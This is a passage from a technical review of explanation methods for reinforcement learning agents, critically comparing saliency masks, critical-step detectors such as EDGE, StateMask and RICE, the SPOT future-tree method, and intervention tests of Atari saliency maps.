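Zuo and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways. Accuracy is the share of test frames for which the agent picks the same action from the masked image as from the full one. For the insertion score, they add pixels to a blank background in order of importance and average the probability of the chosen action along the way, so a high score is good. For the deletion score, they remove pixels in the same order, and a low score is good.

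They measured robustness with the Local Lipschitz Estimate (LLE), the largest ratio of the change in the mask to the change in the image across slightly altered images. They measured complexity with sparseness, an index of how unequally the importance is spread over the pixels. A mask that keeps 10% of the pixels at full strength and removes the rest has a sparseness of 90%.

The comparison included five other methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the effects of hiding patches, while RISE averages the effects of many random masks. SARFA perturbs the image as Greydanus and colleagues do but isolates the effect on the chosen action. Explainer learns masks, as VisionMask does, but its inventors designed it for image classifiers. These are the percentages for Super Mario Bros.:

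| Method | Accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | LLE (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 16.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 63.3 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 38.1 | 81.2 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 | 38.0 | 82.3 |

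VisionMask had the highest accuracy and insertion score in all six environments, and the best deletion score in all but Mario. Its accuracy ranged from 87.8% in VizDoom, a 3D shooting game, to 99.6% in Seaquest.

The accuracy comparison favours the learned methods because they are trained for almost exactly this test, while the perturbation maps were not designed to work as masks. The maps' 16.9% accuracy in Mario is close to the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven actions. Insertion and deletion are fairer because they use only the order of the pixels, but they fill the gaps with the same background that VisionMask saw in training. The choice of filler matters a lot, since the insertion score fell from 67.5 to 51.7 when Zuo and colleagues used black instead.

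VisionMask's lead on insertion and deletion is weak evidence of faithfulness in the two environments with DQN agents. These agents' Q-values are often so close together that converting them to probabilities gives nearly equal numbers, so the two metrics measure very little. In VizDoom, which has seven actions, an undecided agent would give each action a probability of 14.3%, and VisionMask scores 14.2 on deletion and 18.1 on insertion. In a highway simulator with five actions, an undecided agent would give each action 20%, and VisionMask scores 19.8 on deletion and 25.8 on insertion.

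RISE has the best robustness in every environment, but its sparseness never exceeds 2%, which means it marks almost the whole image evenly. High robustness doesn't make a map useful, since a map that never changed would be perfectly robust. Zuo and colleagues argue that VisionMask best balances robustness and sparseness. That is reasonable for most of the environments, but in VizDoom only LIME was less robust than VisionMask, and only RISE was less sparse.

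They also added the parts of the loss one by one in Mario. With the action part alone, the insertion score was 56.7 and the sparseness 24.0. Adding the remainder part left both almost unchanged, at 56.5 and 23.8. Adding the area part raised them to 67.6 and 62.3. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the plain penalty on size, which SSINet already had. They did not test the area part without the remainder part, so the remainder part may still help when the two are combined.

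The paper reports the sparseness of VisionMask's default version in Mario as 82.3 in the main results but 62.3 in these tests, and does not explain the difference. The gap is larger than many of the differences between methods.

### Sixty-three participants and some edited frames

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine frames from Mario, Enduro and Seaquest, each with the agent's action and VisionMask's map. They asked a yes-or-no question, whether the map helped participants understand the decision, and over 89% said yes. According to the paper's appendix, the answers reflected whether the explanation seemed reasonable and fitted the participants' own understanding, so the study tested plausibility.

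Participants saw only VisionMask's maps and never judged a frame without one, so the study can't show that these maps are better than LIME's or that they improve anyone's understanding. Participants would have needed a task to test this, such as predicting the agent's next action with and without the map. Greydanus and colleagues came closer when they asked students to pick the more robust agent before and after seeing saliency maps.

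The edited frames are better evidence because they involve the agent. Zuo and colleagues erased an object that VisionMask had highlighted and ran the agent again:

- Mario moved left, away from a Piranha Plant. Without the plant, he jumped right.
- A submarine in Seaquest fired while a shark followed it. Without the shark, it stopped firing.
- Another submarine was about to dive with a full tank, and the oxygen bar had received 53.51% of the mask's importance. With half of the bar erased, the submarine stayed at the surface.
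- Mario jumped right at a brick wall. Without the wall, he jumped right with acceleration, but erasing the ground behind him changed nothing.

The oxygen example is especially convincing because a half-empty bar occurs in normal play. Other edits produce scenes the agent has probably never seen, such as an Enduro frame missing most of the race track. An odd reaction to such a frame is weak evidence of how the agent normally drives. The brick wall example is useful because it includes a control, the ground behind Mario.

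These are selected cases, so they can't show how often the masks are right. It would be more informative to measure how often erasing the object VisionMask highlighted changes the action, compared with erasing an unhighlighted object of similar size.

### Should an explanation match actions or rewards?

SSINet and VisionMask both assume that a good mask preserves the agent's action. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* objects that preserving the action explains only the neural network, since the agent is trained to earn reward. Suppose a car moves left by 0.12 to avoid an oncoming vehicle, but moving by 0.15 would have earned the same reward. A mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may include details that are irrelevant to avoiding the vehicle.

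The paper's alternative, RL-in-RL, trains the mask to preserve the reward:

r̃ = −D(R(s, π(s)), R(s, π(m × s)))

R is the environment's reward for an action, and D is the distance between the two rewards. A penalty of α‖m‖₁ again keeps the mask small. In the steering example above, if the one-line and two-line masks both kept the car safely in its lane for the same reward, the reward term would be zero for both. Any positive penalty would then favour the one-line mask.

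SSINet can train by backpropagating the error through the agent, but backpropagation doesn't work through an environment whose reward function is unknown. RL-in-RL therefore treats choosing the mask as a new reinforcement learning task and uses PPO for training. Each episode lasts one step, so both actions start from the same state. A longer version compares total reward over several steps, and the agent sees the masked image only at the first step.

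On Atari, RL-in-RL scored 2,802.43 in Enduro and 2,560.77 in Seaquest, 2% and 9% above SSINet, and 738.46 in Space Invaders, slightly below SSINet. The paper's figures for SSINet and the two older methods are identical to those of Shi and colleagues, so those methods were probably not rerun. Without a measure of spread, such small differences don't show that either method is better.

In Duckietown, the action-matching mask highlighted the left white, middle yellow and right white lines. RL-in-RL highlighted mainly the right white line, and the left one only when no other line was in view. The researchers then removed the lines from the road one at a time and measured the agent's return over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right line. They conclude that the attention to the yellow line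 was redundant.

To check whether the training procedure was responsible, they also used the RL-in-RL setup with a reward for matching actions. The yellow line came back, so the cause is the objective, not how the network was optimised.

But the removal test measures return, and an agent can earn the same return with different actions. The car may steer differently without the yellow line and still stay in its lane. If so, the line influences the agent's steering, even though the agent doesn't need it to stay in the lane. Comparing the agent's steering on the same frames with and without the line would test this directly.

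Another test is less persuasive than it looks. The researchers trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line, and the action-matching mask still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the explanation is false, since the new agent's decisions "obviously" have nothing to do with the line. But a network can respond strongly to something it never saw in training, so the line may have influenced those decisions.

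The paper's second argument is that action matching would give the same explanation for two agents that both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid one, because they take the same action. But the mask has to work for a particular network, and agents trained on different tasks have different networks, which may need different parts of the image. If the two networks were identical, the same explanation would be correct for both, since a trained network doesn't receive its reward as an input.

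Matching rewards also has a weakness when rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps had a nonzero reward. For most frames, every action gives zero reward at that step, so an empty mask preserves the reward perfectly and has the smallest penalty. The researchers nevertheless show sensible-looking masks for games with rare rewards and take them as a sign that the method works there. Those masks may come more from the feature layers that RL-in-RL reuses from the agent than from the reward. The version that adds up rewards over several steps should help if it includes enough future steps.

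The objection therefore holds when the goal is to find which parts of a scene the agent needs to perform well, because reward matching is better suited to that. The researchers compare these parts to a "safety boundary". But explaining why the agent took a particular action requires a mask that preserves that action. The researchers concede that action-matching masks help people predict what the agent will do, and they suggest using both kinds of mask.

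The dispute also affects SSINet's quality scores. Shi and colleagues counted the centre line as a true feature because people would use it and the task rewards driving near the middle of the right lane, but the removal test suggests that an agent can learn to drive without it.

### Building the mask into the agent

SSINet, VisionMask and RL-in-RL all add a mask to a trained agent. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) instead built the mask into the agent with their Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE). They wanted to correct attention maps, which are often slightly offset from the objects they should mark.

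The shift comes from the convolutional layers, which scan the image through overlapping windows. One object can then appear in several features, and stretching the feature map back over the image puts the object in the wrong place. For windows that are 8 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart on an 84-pixel frame, Pham and Cangelosi's formula gives a shift of up to about 4 pixels, which is wider than the ball in Pong.

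IFE's first layers use windows that don't overlap, so that each feature belongs to one patch of the image. Two further layers give each patch a score eᵢ, which becomes a weight:

wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

The agent multiplies each patch's features by that patch's weight and passes the results to ordinary convolutional layers, which help it learn efficiently. The whole agent trains for reward as usual, with no separate penalty on the size of the mask. The weights add up to 1, so one patch can gain weight only if others lose it.

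Pham and Cangelosi added IFE to a version of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames. Scores are scaled so that 100% is the human level. The published table seems to have the mean and median reversed. It gives the baseline a median of 922.43% and a mean of 139.75%, but with that median, at least 29 of the 57 games would have reached 922%, and the mean would be at least 469% unless other scores were far below zero. The table below therefore swaps them.

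| Agent | Probable mean | Probable median |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 922.43% | 139.75% |
| Attention with overlapping windows | 955.48% | 145.99% |
| IFE without the ordinary convolutional layers | 896.16% | 133.52% |
| Full IFE | 944.36% | 157.21% |

The full version scored above the baseline on both measures, so including the mask did not noticeably harm performance. Leaving out the ordinary convolutional layers lowered both scores.

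The evidence that the masks explain anything is much weaker. Pham and Cangelosi report clear and accurate masks in all 57 games, but they judged this by eye, without a user study or a test that removes the highlighted patches. They also had to repeat training in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent sometimes learned to do nothing and the masks were blurred.

IFE's weights, like AOC's, are part of the agent's computation, but they don't measure how much each patch influences the action. A patch with a weight of 0.01 and a feature value of 50 passes on 0.5, as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and a feature value of 1. The later layers can also amplify some patches and discard others, so a patch with a high weight may have little effect on the action.

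Pham and Cangelosi trained an agent on one of two games, Krull or Hero, ran it on the other, and found that its masks carried over. They take this as a sign that the masks are reliable on unfamiliar images, but it could equally mean that the mask picks out whatever looks like an object, whether or not the agent has learned how to respond to it.

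## Finding the decisive moments of an episode: EDGE and StateMask

A mask over the image explains one action at a time, but an agent that loses a game may have taken hundreds. Two methods narrow these down to a few time steps. EDGE trains a model to predict an episode's result and picks out the steps weighted most heavily in the prediction. StateMask looks for steps where a random action would not change the reward, and treats the rest as critical.

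### EDGE: predicting the result from the whole episode

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) use only an agent's recorded states, actions and final rewards, without access to its policy network or value function. For Pong, they trained their model on 21,500 episodes, padded to 200 steps each and labelled as won or lost.

A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, turns each step into a latent vector h. A small second network turns the last of these vectors into a vector e that summarises the episode. A Gaussian process then gives each step a number f. This is a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs, and a kernel defines the similarity, as in the relevance vector machine. EDGE's kernel has two parts:

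k = a² k_step(h, h′) + b² k_episode(e, e′)

The first part compares two steps, and the second compares the episodes they belong to. Suppose training sets a² to 0.6 and b² to 0.4. If two steps have a similarity of 0.9 and their episodes have a similarity of 0.1, the total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the episodes also had a similarity of 0.9, the total would be 0.90.

An exact fit would require a matrix with one row for every recorded step, or 4.3 million rows for Pong, and the computation grows with the cube of that number. EDGE avoids this by using inducing points, which are positions in the latent space that stand in for the full data. Training maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which moves the points to where they best summarise the data. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, 100 points were enough for Pong and 600 for two games with simulated robots. Like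 relevance vectors, inducing points keep the model small, but they are not recorded steps, so people cannot inspect them as examples.

The last layer is linear, which is what makes the model interpretable:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

Here y is the final reward and w_t is the importance of step t. For games that end in a win or a loss, a softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, so fewer steps stand out.

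### Why EDGE's weights are hard to interpret

The weights are the same for every episode, so step 100 has the same weight whether the ball is crossing the middle of the screen or the point is already over. To adapt the explanation to a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the globally important ones. They also tried using a small network to compute separate weights for each episode, but fidelity was slightly worse.

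The episode part of the kernel causes a less obvious problem. It gives every step of an episode the same contribution, because all the steps share one vector e. If we write f_t as a·u_t + b·v, where u_t comes from the step and v from the episode, the prediction becomes

y = a(w₁u₁ + … + w_T u_T) + b·v(w₁ + … + w_T) + noise

The episode's contribution depends on the sum of the weights, not on how they are distributed across the steps. If v is enough to tell a win from a loss, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a two-step episode can predict equally well, although they emphasize different steps. This may be a problem in Pong and one of the robot games, since the supplement reports that their episodes formed two clusters, one of wins and one of losses.

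EDGE's high accuracy in predicting results doesn't prove that it finds the decisive moments. It predicted the result correctly for 99.9% of test episodes in Pong and for more than 99% in both robot games, but its input includes the end of the episode, where the result is often visible. Attention, one of the alternative methods, was equally accurate in Pong.

### Testing the steps by replacing actions

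Guo and colleagues therefore tested the selected steps on the agent itself. They took the most important steps in an episode, found the longest unbroken run among them and replayed the recorded actions up to its start. They then used random actions for the length of the run and let the agent finish the game. If the steps matter, the final reward should change a lot. The score is

log(l / T) − log(d / d_max)

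where l is the length of the run, T is the length of the episode, d is the change in reward and d_max is the largest possible change. Lower is better. For a run of 10 steps out of 200 that changes the reward by half the maximum on average, the score is log 0.05 − log 0.5 ≈ −2.3.

The comparison covered Pong and the two robot games. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shootout. The alternatives also predict the final reward from a sequence:

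- Gradient maps mark the steps to which a recurrent network's prediction is most sensitive.
- Rudder divides the predicted reward among the steps.
- Attention and Rationale Net learn weights on the input steps before making the prediction.

EDGE scored best in all three games, according to the paper's plots. This is better evidence than its accuracy, because the test changes what the agent does.

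The score has two weaknesses. In a game that ends in a win or a loss, d is zero whenever the result stays the same, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula only works on averaged changes. The score can also favour very short runs. One step out of 200 with an average change of 5% scores −2.3, which is better than the −1.8 for 20 steps with a change of 60%. This can give an advantage to methods whose important steps are scattered. A later version of the test removes that advantage by giving every method a window of the same length.

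### StateMask: where a random action makes no difference

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the replacement of actions into the method. A second network, the mask network, reads each state and outputs 0 or 1. With 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. With 1, a different action, drawn at random, replaces it. The agent doesn't change, and the mask network learns to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(agent)|

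where η is the expected total reward. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask network leaves the agent's action alone.

This is a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent is part of the environment and the mask network is the learner. The absolute value makes training awkward, because raising the masked agent's reward whenever it is too low and lowering it whenever it is too high could keep overshooting. Cheng and colleagues derive a substitute objective that limits each update so that, in theory, the gap never grows. Their training curves show the gap shrinking until it levels off.

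A mask that never replaces an action has a gap of zero and explains nothing, so the objective includes a bonus for replacing actions. But the published settings give this bonus a weight of zero in five of the ten games, including StarCraft II, so nothing in the objective favours replacing actions in those games. Cheng and colleagues report that fidelity varied little with the weight in the two games where they tested this.

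The masked agents kept most of their reward. The gap averaged 5.17% of the original agent's reward across the ten games, and the largest was 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu. These figures would be more informative with the share of actions replaced in each game, because an agent can easily keep its reward if few of its actions change.

### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent in a shooting game can fire or hold its fire, and earns a reward of 1 if it destroys two ships. The first ship is in range at steps 6 and 7, and a hit at either step destroys it. The second is in range only at step 8. The agent fires at all three steps. Firing has no effect at the other seven steps. The last column subtracts a bonus of 0.01 for every replaced action, and the best mask is the one with the lowest total.

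| Steps with a replaced action | Reward | Gap | Gap minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–5, 9, 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 1–6, 9, 10 | 1 | 0 | **−0.08** |
| 1–5, 7, 9, 10 | 1 | 0 | **−0.08** |
| 1–7, 9, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

Two masks tie for first place. One keeps the agent's actions at steps 6 and 8, and the other keeps those at steps 7 and 8. Either pair is enough to win, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Replacing the actions one at a time would make only step 8 look important, because the agent still wins when step 6 or step 7 alone is changed.

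### Prediction and influence

EDGE could explain the same episodes differently. Suppose the screen at step 10 shows whether any ships are left. A model that puts all its weight on step 10 predicts every result correctly, even though the agent's action there cannot affect the result. An early step can also predict the outcome without influencing it. Suppose the second ship sometimes starts much closer and is then easier to hit. A frame at step 1 that shows the ship close predicts a win, although firing at step 1 achieves nothing.

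EDGE's weights describe correlations in recorded episodes. A step can correlate with the result because it shows a consequence of the decisive action, or because the step and the result both depend on the starting position. StateMask measures an action's effect by changing the action and letting the game continue. In one StarCraft II game, it marked the early building decisions as critical and the last steps as unimportant. By those last steps, the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would attack the remaining buildings automatically. The same steps could have been very informative for a model that predicts the winner.

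In practice, the two kinds of step often coincide. In Pong games that the agent won, EDGE highlighted the moments when it hit the ball, and StateMask highlighted the ball's approach to its paddle. In games it lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. The agent was already out of position by then, so the mistake may have come earlier.

Influence also has limits as an explanation. A step can be critical whether the agent acted correctly or made a mistake, and it can seem unimportant because every available action is equally bad. Cheng and colleagues also point out that StateMask may mark neither of two steps if a random action at one raises the reward and a random action at the other lowers it by the same amount, because the total stays the same.

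StateMask scored best on the fidelity test in all ten games, which ranged from balancing a pole to Connect 4 and StarCraft II. Cheng and colleagues compared it with EDGE and with two methods that use the agent's own value estimates. One selects the states with the highest value, and the other, LazyMDP, selects those where the best Q-value is furthest above the average. They tested each method on 500 episodes per game and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. StateMask's lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

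StateMask had an advantage in this test because both its training and the test use random actions. VisionMask benefited from a similar overlap. The result still shows that StateMask is good at finding steps where random actions hurt the agent's performance. The test doesn't measure how well it finds steps where the agent's second choice would have led to a different outcome, which may be more relevant to a mistake.

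Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which method's highlighted steps best matched their intuition about videos of Kick-And-Defend. Of these, 71% chose StateMask for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. This measures plausibility, and StateMask did less well on the weaker agent, which is the kind that most needs explaining.

### RICE and the assumption behind its simpler mask

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces StateMask's objective with a simpler one, in which the mask network maximises the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each replaced action. This removes the absolute value and lets ordinary PPO train the network. Training took 16.8% less time on average, with fidelity scores comparable to StateMask's.

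The simplification assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. If so, replacing actions cannot raise the expected reward, and maximising the masked agent's reward is the same as minimising the gap. But the assumption fails wherever the agent makes a bad enough mistake. Suppose the agent in the shooting game holds its fire at step 8. The replacement action is then to fire, which wins the game. This creates a gap of 1, so StateMask keeps step 8 as critical. RICE's objective favours replacing the action, so RICE counts the step that lost the game as unimportant.

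The StateMask paper had already tested nearly the same simplification, under the name PPOMask, on four agents that played below their potential. Cheng and colleagues found that its fidelity was poor and that the masked agents did better than the originals. In Breakthrough, a board game, the gap in reward was 28.57% with PPOMask and 12.89% with StateMask. They concluded that such a mask may ignore the states that cause an agent to fail. This warning applies directly to RICE, which is meant for agents that have stopped improving. Its comparable fidelity scores are reassuring for the agents it was tested on, but may not hold for weaker ones.

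### Repairing the agent at the critical steps

All three papers use the critical steps to improve the agent. Guo and colleagues replayed lost episodes ten times each, with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored its states and actions in a table. The repaired agent follows the table when it meets a stored state, and otherwise plays as before. These are the changes in its win rate over 500 games, in percentage points:

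| Steps chosen by | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| Rudder | +1.89 | +1.76 | +0.96 |
| Gradient maps | −1.13 | +0.92 | +1.17 |
| Attention | −0.58 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Rationale Net | −3.66 | +1.68 | +1.21 |

The gains are small, and EDGE's lead over all four alternatives was statistically significant only in You-Shall-Not-Pass. A larger table can also reduce the gain. In Pong, the gain rose to 4.84 points with 20 replays per lost episode but fell to 0.80 with 30. Guo and colleagues explain that the same state can occur in games the agent would have won, where the stored action may turn a win into a loss.

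Cheng and colleagues later tried this repair again in the two robot games. Repairing at EDGE's steps produced no gain in either game, and no method's steps produced a gain of more than 0.75 points. Either the agents had little to repair or the original gains depended on details of the setup.

A different repair worked much better. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass often lost to an opponent trained to confuse it by falling over in odd ways. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at the steps that EDGE marked as critical in lost games, and the runner's win rate rose by 35.30 points. Hiding the opponent at steps chosen by other methods raised it by 8.54 to 25.42 points. This supports their explanation that the runner lost because seeing the opponent disrupted its behavior. Both papers also disturbed agents at critical steps, which usually reduced their wins more than disturbing them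 at steps chosen by other methods.

StateMask's repair continues the agent's training from the start of the critical steps. Well-trained agents gained between 0.47 and 2.47 points in six games. Weaker agents gained much more:

| Steps chosen by | Pong | Kick-And-Defend | Connect 4 | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | +13.60 | +10.26 | +37.60 | +69.00 |
| LazyMDP | +12.00 | +4.78 | +36.20 | +68.80 |
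| Highest value | +5.40 | +8.43 | +35.80 | +65.80 |
| EDGE | +5.80 | +7.42 | +24.80 | +68.40 |

Three of these four agents came from halfway through training, so we expect further training to help them wherever it starts. In Breakthrough, the choice of steps made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues don't report how much the agents would have gained from restarting at random points or from ordinary training of the same length.

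RICE includes both comparisons. It starts some training episodes from a critical state and the others from the normal beginning, so that the agent doesn't become too specialised. To find a critical state, it runs the original agent for an episode and picks the most important step. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows average final rewards before and after this training; higher is better. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that learn to move forward.

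| Task | Before | Ordinary PPO training | StateMask's repair | RICE with random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559.44 | 3,638.75 | 3,652.06 | 3,648.98 | 3,663.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024.09 | 2,133.31 | 2,085.28 | 2,132.01 | 2,138.89 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

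StateMask's own repair method made the agent worse in network defence and driving. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the method always restarts from critical states. When they tested the mixture, restarting from a critical state in a quarter or half of the episodes worked best.

The comparison with random states shows how much the explanation contributes. In HalfCheetah, random states gave 94% of RICE's improvement, so the explanation's choice of states hardly mattered. In driving, they gave only 21%, and in network defence they made the agent worse. The explanation seems more useful when a few moments decide the result than when a robot's reward builds up over many similar steps.

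As with Dao's replayed snapshots, the gains support the explanations only indirectly. RICE may restart from states where the agent already acts perfectly, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and the agent has little to learn there. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state and an agent that already visits the states a good policy would visit.

### SPOT: showing where the alternatives lead

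Identifying a critical step shows when the choice of action mattered, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) addresses this with SPOT, which samples possible futures and arranges them in a tree. From the current state, SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's policy, groups identical ones and simulates each distinct action once. It repeats this from every resulting state until the tree is three steps deep. Each branch shows how often the policy chose that action, and each state can include its reward and the critic's estimate.

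With four actions, the tree can have 84 states below the first, which is too many to study at every decision. SPOT therefore reduces it to two paths. One follows the most frequent action at each step, and the other starts with the second most frequent action. SPOT compares the two paths with a scoring rule to recommend whether a human operator should trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. They placed a stationary car on one lane, and a queue built up beyond the range of the agent's sensors. Soon afterwards, the agent strongly preferred to keep the current lights, but SPOT recommended a change because the alternative path had shorter expected waiting times. SHAP, a method that divides credit for an action among the current inputs, showed only which sensor readings favoured the agent's choice.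 Those readings looked normal, so no explanation based only on them could have revealed the queue. A list of critical steps would not have described the better alternative either.

The case is less conclusive than it appears. The warning came only two decisions, or ten simulated seconds, after the car stopped, when the queue can't have been long. Gozlan and Goldman don't compare this moment with the same moment on a clear road, so SPOT might have recommended the change even without the stopped car. They also don't report whether following the advice reduced waiting times. The tree comes from a simulator that presumably contained the stopped car, whereas an operator's simulator would include a real breakdown only if someone had reported it.

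Sampling from the agent's policy can also miss the alternative that matters. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples, so if the agent is confidently wrong, the tree may not include the right action. Including every available action at the first step would avoid this with little extra computation. Three decisions cover only 15 seconds of traffic, so a delay that builds up over several minutes would show in the tree only if the critic's estimates accounted for it.

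## Testing whether the explanation matches the agent: interventions on Atari games

VisionMask and StateMask scored best on tests that closely resembled their own training, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen ran one in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They restated the kinds of conclusions people draw from saliency maps as predictions, then changed the game to see whether the predictions held.

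### Forty-six claims and three experiments

They first surveyed 90 papers. Eleven of these used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 in total. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with an experiment. Two of the experiments were Annasamy and Sycara's edited games, with the extra pellet and the inverted formation of ships. The third concerned a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers ran the agent several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

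One paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims and tested none of them, so it heavily affects the survey's figure of 7%. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim, which is still few.

Some claims could not be tested. For example, Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. They recommend that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. Written this way, a popular claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and it steers the ball towards the tunnel.

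To test such claims, they used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. Toybox changes the game itself and then draws the matching screen, whereas blurring a patch changes only the pixels. Experimenters still have to avoid changing too much. Mirroring the wall preserves the tunnel, but teleporting the player may alter what is being tested.

### Moving the tunnel

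The Breakout agent was an actor-critic trained for 40 million steps. In the original frame, the agent's map highlighted the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and expected the highlight to move with them. Instead, the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They present these results as plots, without numerical values.

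This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. But because Breakout is deterministic, an agent may dig in the same place every game and learn to aim only there. The experiment also measured only the map, so the agent might have steered the ball into the moved tunnel even though the map no longer highlighted it. Letting the agent play on and counting how often the ball entered the tunnel would have tested the behaviour directly.

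### A false score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. This suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
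- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early. Although the agent played very differently, the maps' highlighting of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as before.

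The agent did depend on the score, as the saliency map suggested, but the map did not show what the agent used the score for. This supports the paper's conclusion that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but can't explain it without further experiments. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps for such agents as still primarily an exploratory tool.

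The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for maps that hide whole objects. The paper's text calls all but one of the four correlations insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Those p-values are probably too small, because they appear to treat 1,000 successive steps as independent. Even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only 7.5% of the variance. Some of the correlation may come from how Atrey and colleagues handled deaths, since they set the highlight to zero at the point where the reward stopped growing.

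### Moving the enemies

Enemies close to the player seemed to stand out more in the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies nearer and farther away. These are the correlations for the blur-based maps, where a negative number means that closer enemies were more salient.

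| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The paper reports no substantial correlation even in ordinary play, but its results show a modest one for all five enemies. That correlation mostly disappeared when the experimenters controlled the distance. Someone who only watched the game would therefore have found support for the claim. Judging from the p-values, most of the intervention samples contained only 100 to 160 frames, which is enough to detect a correlation of −0.3 but not reliably one of −0.2.

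As in Breakout, the experiment measured saliency. It did not test whether the agent avoided the enemies.

### Inserting and deleting pixels

Atrey's approach requires a person to formulate each claim and design an experiment to test it. Automatic tests instead use the map's ranking of the pixels, as the deletion and insertion scores for VisionMask did. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same idea applied to an agent's overall performance, as in the fidelity tests of EDGE and StateMask.

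The two tests can give different results. Suppose an agent receives two frames that both show the ball. It gives "left" a probability of 0.9 if the ball is visible in at least one of them and 0.3 otherwise. The displayed score has no effect. The table shows the average probability over the four stages of each test.

| Order of importance in the map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
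|---|---|---|
| First ball, second ball, score | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| First ball, score, second ball | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score, first ball, second ball | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Using both tests reveals more than either does alone. Insertion gives the same result for the first two maps, although one of them ranks the useless score above a ball, and deletion gives the same result for the last two, although one of them ranks the score first.

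Huber and colleagues used only insertion in their benchmark because they considered deletion too similar to the way their maps were made. They tested DQN agents on 1,000 states from each of four games: Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They filled the hidden area with black pixels or random noise, then restored 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame, at each step. They measured either the Q-value or the advantage, and used random maps as a baseline.

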